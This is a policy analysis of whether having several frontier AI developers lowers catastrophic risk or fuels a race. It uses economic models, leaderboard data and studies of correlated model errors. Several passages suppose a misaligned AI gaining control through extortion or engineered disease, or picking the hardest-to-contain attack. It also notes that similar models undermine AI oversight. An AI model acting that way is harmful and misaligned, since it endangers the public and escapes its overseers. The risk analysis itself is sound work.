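# Several AI developers or one: whether independent projects reduce risk or drive a race

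## What the question asks and how many projects there are

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then produce writing, computer code and plans of action. People who worry about where AI is heading disagree about whether the world is safer with several such developers, few, or only one. Some think each additional developer provides another chance to get the technology right and can keep watch on the others. Others think more competition would make every developer hurry.

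A project is an organisation, or a group under one command, that develops AI at or near the frontier, uses its own staff and computing power, and makes its own decisions. The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Google DeepMind is a project, but a firm that rents another company's model to build a product is not, because it has no say in what its supplier trains next.

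Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some definitions are weaker. For example, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) required only that the system can reason across a wide range of domains. Present systems arguably meet that definition, but they do not meet the stronger one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the office of a research institute, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

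Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, not by writing down its goals, so it can learn a goal that scored well in training but differs from the one they wanted. This is mostly a nuisance in a program that only answers questions, but a misaligned system that can operate computers for days is a danger to people who never chose to use it. Outsiders therefore have an interest in how many organisations build such systems.

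Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival may get ahead. This pressure can arise even when no developer has bad intentions. For example, a company that would gladly test a model for three more months may release it now because a competitor's model is due next week.

### Four quantities behind "more developers"

The phrase "more developers" conflates the number of projects with how independent they are, how close they are in capability, and how much the winner gains over the runner-up. Formal work on AI races has long distinguished such factors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, treats the number of teams, the gap in capability and the enmity between teams separately.

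The number of projects can rise without much change in how hard developers race or how much their approaches differ. For example, a new laboratory that starts two years behind gives the leaders little reason to hurry, and if it copies their published methods, it also adds little variety.

AI projects can become less independent even if their number stays the same. If five companies each have their own technique for making a model refuse dangerous requests, and then all adopt the one that works best, there are still five separately run companies, but any flaw in that technique now affects all of their models.

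A single release can change how close developers are to each other, even if no new company enters the field. A developer with a year's lead can spend an extra month on testing and stay in front, but a week's lead is too short for that.

The winner's gain depends on technology, markets and law. If customers spread their spending over several suppliers, the company in second place still earns well. If the first project to reach AGI could use it to improve its own systems so quickly that nobody ever caught up, second place would be worth almost nothing. A government could reduce the winner's gain by taxing it heavily or requiring the winner to share the technology, without changing the number of companies.

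Decisions usually change several of these quantities at once. A merger of the two leading companies reduces the number of projects by one and probably lengthens the lead over the third. A state that funds a national laboratory may get a project that is quite independent of the others and far behind them. So a finding about one quantity, such as that close rivals cut corners, is not enough to establish whether a tenth laboratory far behind the rest does any harm.

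### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument for having several projects rests on three claims.

1. Projects fail for different reasons. If one developer's safety method turns out not to work, another developer, using another method, may still succeed. Evidence on this would come from what the developers share (suppliers, training techniques, staff) and from tests of whether their models go wrong on the same inputs.
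2. One success can protect everyone. A project with a safe and very capable system could use it to find weaknesses in the world's software, to detect attacks, or to show the others how to build theirs safely. Economists call this a "best shot" situation, and whether AI is one depends largely on whether defenders with good systems can keep up with attackers who have bad ones.
3. Rivals expose each other's faults. A competitor has the expertise to examine a product closely and a commercial motive to do it, a point that also appears in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The evidence to look for is cases in which one developer found a fault in another's system and something changed as a result.

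These three claims are supposed to show that an added project lowers the risk of catastrophe. The claim that projects fail for different reasons supports that conclusion only if one success is enough. If a single failure is enough to harm everyone, more independent projects mean more chances of that failure. The claim that rivals check each other could hold even if the other two were false.

The argument against also has three premises.

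4. Being first pays. The first developer to reach a new level of capability gets customers and investment, and perhaps a lasting advantage. The revenues of leaders and followers bear on this, and so does the length of time for which a lead lasts.
5. Safety costs time. Testing a model, fixing what the tests turn up and securing it against theft take weeks, and they use staff and computing power that could go into the next model. The developers' record of delayed releases is relevant here. The premise weakens to the extent that customers prefer safer models and can tell which ones those are.
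6. The harm is shared. If an AI system causes a catastrophe, most of the damage falls on people outside the company that built it, so the company weighs only its own part of the risk. Liability law bears on this, as does the plain question of who has paid for accidents so far.

The conclusion that each added rival lowers safety at every project goes further than the premises. They explain why a developer with any rival would take more risk than the public would choose. They don't show that adding a sixth rival makes things worse, since the change from one developer to two could cause most of the harm. Evidence for this stronger claim has to come from models and experiments that vary the number of competitors, and even in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually, but not always, add danger.

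The six premises in the two sets could all be true. The dispute would then be about whether the variety and scrutiny an added project contributes outweigh the loss of safety it causes at existing projects.

### The field in late 2026

The number of projects depends on how near the frontier a project must be to count. Baum's 2017 survey was the first of its kind. Its successor, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 projects across 37 countries, according to the publications list in *Artificial Intelligence*, by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published both surveys. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum treat this number as a lower bound.

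Far fewer organisations are near the frontier. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists the best model from each of nine developers as of June 2026, with its score. The last column converts each gap in score into months, assuming that the frontier rises 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of its pace since September 2024.

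| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
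| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

The number of projects depends on how far behind the leader a project can be and still count. In June 2026, a limit of one month gave two projects, a limit of six months gave four, all American, and a limit of a year gave at least nine. People who say "there are only two or three companies that matter" and people who say "there are a dozen labs" may be looking at the same data.

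The estimate of the lag in months is uncertain. Each score has an uncertainty range of several points on either side, so the ranges for Alibaba's and OpenAI's best models overlap slightly. Converting points to months is also imprecise. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would mean a lag of seven months. But when Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, an average gap of 8 points since January 2026 went with a lag of only four months. However, the score that Alibaba reached in May 2026 almost exactly matched that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro six months earlier. Four to seven months is a fair range for the lag between the best Chinese and the best American models in mid-2026. For 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI put the average at seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14, and every model at the frontier in those years came from the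 United States.

By November the order had changed again. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between the 9th and the 18th of the month. A different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Points on that index can't be converted into months of lead, but Google was clearly back in the leading group, and its return did not depend on any company being founded or closed.

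Which company leads also depends on the measure, and between September and November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each ahead on at least one test. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index but three points below it on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*), and GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of high-value professional work built by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

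AI models now hold the lead for less time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days. By June 2026, seventeen later models had taken the top place, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That count treats any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of the seventeen changes may be noise.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times, but it counts changes between models, and some of those took place inside one company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was followed by OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI was in front for 194 days in a row. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's scores, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4, or roughly one every three and a half months, in data that run to a somewhat later date. This is the better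 number for a question about developers, and it describes a close field in which the lead changes less often than the seven-week figure suggests.

These figures give mixed support to the premise that being first is valuable. If past patterns held, a company that added four months of testing to every model would often see a rival take the lead before it released anything, which is the kind of pressure that worries people who fear a race. But if first place lasts a few months and the companies that lose it keep competing and regain it, then taking the lead has not so far ended the competition. Leaderboards from 2023 to 2026 are weak evidence about whether that will stay true closer to AGI.

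### Who has to choose

The question is a practical one for at least three groups, and each of them controls something different.

Founders of new laboratories, and the people who fund and join them, decide whether to add another project. A founder who expects to be more careful than the existing companies can argue that her laboratory would add useful variety. She also has to consider how her entry would affect other developers' timetables, which depends on how close to the lead she aims to get. In November, Thinking Machines Lab, a young American company, and China's Baidu released lower-cost models, PYMNTS reports. Entering with models like these probably puts much less pressure on the leaders than trying to overtake them would.

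Governments face a larger version of the choice, because a state could replace several projects with one. Calls for this now appear in ordinary political commentary. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues against leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Forethought studied the narrower case of a single Western project and found it very unclear whether a merger would do good or harm. A government that merges its own country's projects does not reduce the number abroad, and the international race may continue or speed up.

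Competition authorities usually presume that more rivals are better, because rivalry lowers prices and improves products. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or to release products later, and an agreement between AI companies to slow down could look very much like that. The companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law on safety grounds. An opinion article, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), calls the petition dubious and says it should end now that the developers have reached an accord with the White House, under which outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Such an exemption would change how hard the projects may compete without changing how many there are.

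## When more attempts help: one success or one failure

Economists made the case for several attempts at one technology long before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, criticised the Air Force for specifying whole weapons before development began. Early guesses about a design are unreliable, so a buyer may do better to start several designs, test them while testing is still cheap, and pay to fully develop one. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) put this argument in mathematical form, and Nelson developed it further in a 1961 paper.

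*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's 1961 example of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, which has a 40% chance, or mediocre. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a mediocre one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the programme costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. Building two in parallel raises the chance of at least one good design to 64% and lowers the averages to $88 million, including the second prototype, and 50.8 months. A third saves about four more months and adds nearly $3 million. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes is the best number.

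RAND's researchers concluded that making more than three or four attempts adds little, according to Lenfle (2011) in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. Competing firms may together make more attempts than that, because each decides for itself whether to join. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worth its cost because it raises the chance of success, but competition can produce too much of it.

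Scherer also points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first disappoints, and a third only when the second does, the average cost drops to $80.4 million but the programme takes 65.7 months. In this example, the main benefit of parallel work is speed. Trying designs in sequence looks better still if developers learn something from each attempt that helps with the next. Nelson's argument is therefore stronger for someone who thinks the world needs AGI soon than for someone who would be happy to wait.

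The most famous case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. One of its hardest tasks was producing fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium whose atoms split in a chain reaction. In May 1942 the programme had five candidate methods. James Conant, one of its leaders, warned that by dropping some of them they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders backed all five, at an expected $100 million each, and carried four into production. The one they dropped, the centrifuge, had been one of the two favourites a year earlier.

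But the methods also complemented each other. By the spring of 1944 no uranium plant had reached the enrichment it needed, and that summer the simplest bomb design turned out not to work with plutonium. The leaders made a plutonium bomb possible by moving most of the laboratory's effort to a back-up design. For uranium, they added another method and then linked the plants, so that each passed partly enriched material to the next. The US Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* says all three plants were needed to make enough enriched uranium for the war's only uranium bomb.

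The Manhattan Project tried its methods under one command, so it is good evidence for trying several methods and much weaker evidence for having several projects. Rival companies that guard their secrets could hardly have connected their plants as the project did. But a single command has to keep choosing to fund methods that look unpromising, while independent companies can pursue them without its permission.

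A bigger difference between these cases and AI is that nobody has the job of testing every developer's AI system and shelving the bad ones. The Air Force loses money on a mediocre prototype, but it can leave the prototype in a hangar. An AI developer may put a misaligned system to work without knowing that it is misaligned. More attempts make it more likely that somebody builds a safe AGI, but also that somebody builds an unsafe one. Whether more attempts help depends on whether the best or the worst one determines what happens to everyone else.

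### Best shot and weakest link

Protection from a dangerous AI system is a public good, because people can't easily be excluded from it and one person's protection doesn't reduce another's. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that markets may supply too little of it, since much of the benefit of a company's precautions goes to others.

How much protection the public gets also depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that they need not add up. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, while in the best-shot case the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both with a city's defences. If the city has one wall of uneven height, its defence depends on the lowest point, but if it has several walls, only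 the highest one matters. For AI, the equivalent of best-shot is the one-success case, in which one safe project is enough to protect everyone, and the equivalent of weakest-link is the one-failure case, in which one unsafe project is enough to harm everyone.

Hirshleifer's main result is that, compared with ordinary public goods, the shortfall is smaller in the weakest-link case and larger in the best-shot case. When the lowest effort determines the outcome, nobody else can make up for it, so each contributor has a reason to match the others. When only the best effort counts, each can hope that somebody else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it. This complicates the case for many projects, because extra projects are most useful when each has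 the most reason to leave the safety work to a rival.

In Varian's model of the weakest-link case, people who find it harder to take care do less of it, and the person who finds it hardest determines the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard to take care, so reliability falls as the group grows. If everyone finds it equally hard and has the same stake, group size makes no difference.

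But Varian's model includes only effort, and AI projects also depend on luck. Suppose that even a careful project has a 10% chance of failing, meaning that it builds a dangerously misaligned system. (The 10% is illustrative, not an estimate.) Suppose also that there are three such projects, whose failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 27.1%. Going from one project to three therefore cuts the risk from 10% to 0.1% if one success is enough for safety, but raises it to 27.1% if one failure is enough for disaster.

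### Between the two cases

Reality is probably between these cases. A safe project might or might not stop another project's failure from becoming a catastrophe. The model below is this report's own illustration, not a result from the literature.

Let *n* be the number of projects and *f* the chance that a given project fails. If at least one project is safe, each failure is contained with probability *k*. If none is safe, there is no project to contain the failures, and the result is a catastrophe.

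Each project then ends up in one of three ways. It is safe, with probability 1 − *f*. Or it fails and the failure is containable, with probability *fk*. Or it fails and nobody can contain it. The world avoids catastrophe if no project ends up in the last way, which has probability (1 − *f* + *fk*)ⁿ. That figure wrongly includes the outcome in which every project fails and every failure is containable, but no safe project exists to do the containing. Subtracting it gives:

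chance of no catastrophe = (1 − *f* + *fk*)ⁿ − (*fk*)ⁿ

With *k* = 0 this becomes the one-failure case, and with *k* = 1 it becomes the one-success case. The table gives results for *f* = 10%. Its last column is the break-even *k*, the value at which several projects are exactly as safe as one.

| Projects | One-success case | One-failure case | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
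| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | none |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59.0% | 77.4% | 95.1% | 0.79 |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% | 0.90 |

Two projects are safer than one if they can contain more than half of each other's failures. Three projects need to contain about two-thirds, and ten need about nine-tenths.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the second project, so someone could think a single project would be dangerous and still see no case for a sixth. At *k* = 0.9, two projects are slightly safer than three, and three are safer than five. A third project improves on two only if *k* is above about 0.92, and even at *k* = 0.99 the best number is three. Once there are two or three projects, at least one safe defender is already very likely, so another project adds little protection but brings its own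 full chance of failure.

As a field becomes more crowded, each new laboratory adds less risk in the one-failure case, but its usefulness in the one-success case shrinks far faster. In the one-failure case, the second project lowers the chance that all are safe by nine percentage points, and the eleventh lowers it by only about 3.5. In the one-success case, a new project makes a difference only if all the others fail, and with ten independent others the chance of that is one in ten billion. A careful newcomer to a crowded field would need some other justification, such as developing a safety method that the others then adopt.

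Rivalry may also raise *f*, because the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this mechanism as familiar. How far racing can raise *f* before three projects are as dangerous as one unhurried project depends heavily on *k*. At *k* = 0.9, each project's failure chance would have to rise from 10% to about 28.5%. At *k* = 0.7, a rise to about 11.4% is enough. People who agree about how much racing harms safety can therefore still disagree about how many projects there should be, because they assume different values of *k*.

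These results rest on strong assumptions. The formula assumes that projects fail independently, but a flaw shared by all of them would leave no safe defender. It also assumes that the projects reach dangerous capability at about the same time and have the same chance of failing.

Another assumption, that *k* stays the same however many safe projects there are, may make several projects look worse than they are. If each safe project instead makes its own independent attempt at containment, with a 50% chance of success, three projects avoid catastrophe with probability 91.8%, up from 85.7% and slightly better than one project. That assumption is generous, though, because defenders with similar tools would tend to miss the same things, and Hirshleifer's result suggests that each might wait for another to act.

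### The objection from risky draws

Forethought's paper on a single Western project weighed racing, the concentration of power and the theft of models. One reply objected that it had left out the simplest argument for having fewer projects. On this view, building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned and misaligned systems. Each project is another draw, and one misaligned system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. It would therefore be sensible to draw rarely and inspect every ball. If a system turned out to be aligned, people would use it for safety research, to raise the share of aligned systems in the urn before anyone drew again.

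This objection doesn't depend on racing, since ten patient and friendly laboratories would still make ten attempts. Racing would make things worse because hurried work makes each attempt more likely to go badly, and fear of losing makes laboratories try more often.

The argument depends on the claim that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The objector gave several reasons for this. People die easily and can't be restored from a copy. They care about their families, so a misaligned system might need to extort only a few of them to gain control. Engineered diseases seem easier to release than to stop. The objector accepted that some defences would work, but thought most of these amount to central control over who may develop advanced AI, for example by controlling computing power.

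The paper's side answered that one good project might save the rest. A careful laboratory could find a reliable way to align AI systems and share it. It could show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, which would alarm every other developer. Or it could prove that safe development is commercially possible, which would take away the others' excuse for neglecting safety.

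These benefits are real, but unlike containment, they make other projects less likely to fail, so in the formula they lower *f* and do not change *k*. They also have to arrive before the other projects fail. The objector doubted that a company would give its competitors something as valuable as a working alignment method. The defender replied that the company could still use its aligned system to produce evidence about whether other systems were aligned.

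The same defender argued that at present levels of capability, and for the next few years, one good project probably does more good than one bad project does harm, but granted that this could reverse once AI systems can design weapons able to end the world. This seems the most plausible position in the exchange, and it implies that the right number of projects could fall as the technology advances. Reducing the number would be hard, because by then each project would have investors, customers and perhaps a government that wanted it to continue.

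### The unilateralist's curse

Having several projects also means having several separate judgements about what is safe, which adds a risk besides bad luck. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who want only the common good, each of whom has the power to take some step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the decision effectively falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

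Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is 41%. If three of the five had to agree before any release, the chance would be under 1%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. By the same reasoning, a developer that alone wants to release should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it is mistaken.

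As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which people in this position would defer in part to the group's judgement. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding this. Conformity would also discourage some AI safety measures, because the first developer to adopt a measure that the rest of the industry considers unnecessary is also acting alone.

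The curse may be weaker or stronger among real developers than in the model. Developers can read each other's published tests, which should bring their judgements closer together and weaken the curse. But unlike the people in the model, they profit from releasing, so a company that wants the revenue needs less optimism to go ahead.

### Attack, defence and who arrives first

No one has measured *k* for AI systems capable of catastrophe, so the argument has to rest on what would make containment easy or hard. Varian's paper includes a short model of an attacker and a defender, in which the chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender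 has to put in as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

Humanity has an enormous stake in containing a dangerous AI system, which ought to favour defence. But the defender in this scenario is a company or a laboratory, which would be paying to clean up a rival's accident. A government could change that by paying for the defence or ordering it.

The effort required also varies from one kind of harm to another. A developer with a strong model can look for software flaws before an attacker exploits them, and one repair can go out to millions of machines. A new disease spreads by itself, while a vaccine needs factories, trials and months of work. So *k* could be high for cyberattacks and low for biological attacks, and a misaligned system that could choose its method would pick the one with the lower *k*. If so, the harm that is hardest to contain should count for more than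 the average.

Timing matters as much as strength. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worries that a very large number of people could become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI.

In the other scenario, a safe AGI comes first, but its defensive advantage is too small to protect anyone from the unsafe ones that soon follow.

The order of arrival can reverse the results in the table. Suppose projects arrive in random order, and a safe project contains 90% of the failures that come after it but none that come before it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then drops from 97.2% to 89.1% for two projects, and from 97.0% to 88.2% for three. Both are slightly worse than a single project. If safety work takes time, careless projects will tend to arrive early, which lowers the chances further. The chances improve if a failed system needs months to become dangerous,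 because a safe project that arrives late could still contain it.

A head start helps only if the safe project can do something useful with it. The objector who spoke of risky draws thought that having an aligned system three months before somebody else's misaligned one would not help much. In mid-2026 the best American models were about four to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is not much longer. That might be enough time to repair a lot of software, but probably not to prepare the world for a new disease.

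Bergal's first scenario also raises the question of which projects to count. She argues that large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams follow closely and can reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. If a hundred groups could each build a dangerous system with a 10% chance of failure, and defenders contained 99% of the failures, the risk of catastrophe would still be about 10%, the same as from one project with no defender. At 90% containment, it would be about 63%. Merging the two or three leading projects would barely change these risks unless the merged project could also keep its methods from spreading.

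## How independent the projects are

The calculations so far assumed that projects fail independently. But projects that share a method, a supplier or an assumption can fail together from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure. Engineers have long known this problem from machines with built-in spares. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson recall an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three copies of a system.

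An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Three projects each have a 10% chance of failing, and half of that chance comes from a shared cause. The shared cause has a 5% chance of occurring, and if it does, all three fail. If it doesn't, each project has about a 5.3% chance of failing independently, which brings its total to 10%.

| | Independent failures | Half from a shared cause | All from a shared cause |
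|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |

If one safe project is enough to protect everyone, going from one project to three lowers the risk from 10% to 5% when the projects share a cause of failure, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. More projects hardly help, because the risk can't fall below the 5% that comes from the shared cause. But if one unsafe project is enough to harm everyone, going from one project to three raises the risk to 19%, compared with 27% if they were independent. The shared cause roughly halves both the benefit and the harm of adding two projects.

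So correlation weakens both sides of the argument but leaves the balance between them almost unchanged. In the containment formula, three projects still need to contain about two-thirds of each other's failures to be as safe as one. Evidence that AI projects are very alike is therefore a reason to shift some attention from how many there are to what they share.

### Programs written separately

The classic test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

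Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and they accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

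Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The common faults appeared at both universities, so shared teaching probably doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. If AI alignment has parts like that, companies could make the same mistakes without sharing researchers or papers.

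Even so, a second program helped a great deal. The failure counts in the paper imply that an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. If failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together about 0.4 times. Adding a second program therefore cut failures to about a fiftieth, compared with nearly a two-thousandth if failures had been independent.

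The experiment was limited because the programs were short, most of the programmers had little experience outside their courses, and everyone worked on the same problem. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Both sides face a more basic problem, which Butler and Finelli of NASA describe in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare, because no one can run enough tests. The problem is worse for AGI, because nobody can build it enough times to measure how often it leads to catastrophe.

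### Language models from different companies

Researchers can at least check whether today's models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random guessing.

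Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models did. On the second leaderboard, the effect of accuracy was about five points, slightly less than the effect of coming from the same company.

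Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each employer uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. This resembles the one-success case, since an applicant needs only one employer to say yes, and the 20 employers provided far fewer than 20 independent chances. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models' low rankings were correct.

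Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with capability in a different way. Two good models agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the researchers built a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 therefore means that two models agree only as often as independent ones would, and a higher score means that they make more of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models were more similar, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

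Most of the models in these two studies are now old, but newer work has similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families judged which of two answers was better. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The average across all pairs was 0.44, which means the six judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. On a second set of questions, about safety, the average was 0.41.

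However, the correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07 on the first set. The experiment does not show why. If the pattern holds more widely, the projects close enough to the leaders to protect the world from a rival's failure may be the most alike, and the projects that add the most variety may be some way behind.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The models' high correlation may be partly due to unforeseeable events, which make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, however differently they think.

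Other evidence suggests more independence. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests everyday calculation, the errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most other models. It made fewer arithmetic errors than they did but more errors in method.

Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how alike models are. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, so two quite different models might both choose it and share more errors than random guessing would produce. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with this by using the other models in the study to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question coincide anyway. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill,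 was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model. Once he allowed for this preference, only a marginal pattern remained.

Leading models from different companies likely share many more errors than independent systems would. None of these studies measured whether the models would also become misaligned together. A wrong exam answer is a different kind of failure from a hidden goal, but the same training produces both, so it would be surprising if the models shared errors but became misaligned independently of one another.

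### What the leading projects share

Nearly all leading models use some form of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that models with another architecture may make similar mistakes, so changing the design might not reduce shared errors much.

Training data may matter more. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four families of models on 300 writing systems and found that their errors were almost the same in direction and size. The paper attributes this to the web text on which all four were trained, and claims that they differ in essentially every other respect. That last claim is too strong, because companies also use similar designs and training methods, but the shared text is a plausible cause.

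Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of another company's model. This technique, called distillation, can pass on the first model's mistakes along with its skills, and outsiders often can't tell when it has been used. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

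The companies also depend on the same few makers of advanced chips. Most of them train on Nvidia's chips and Google uses its own, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces both. A war or an accident in Taiwan could therefore delay every project at once, though it would not make any of the models misaligned.

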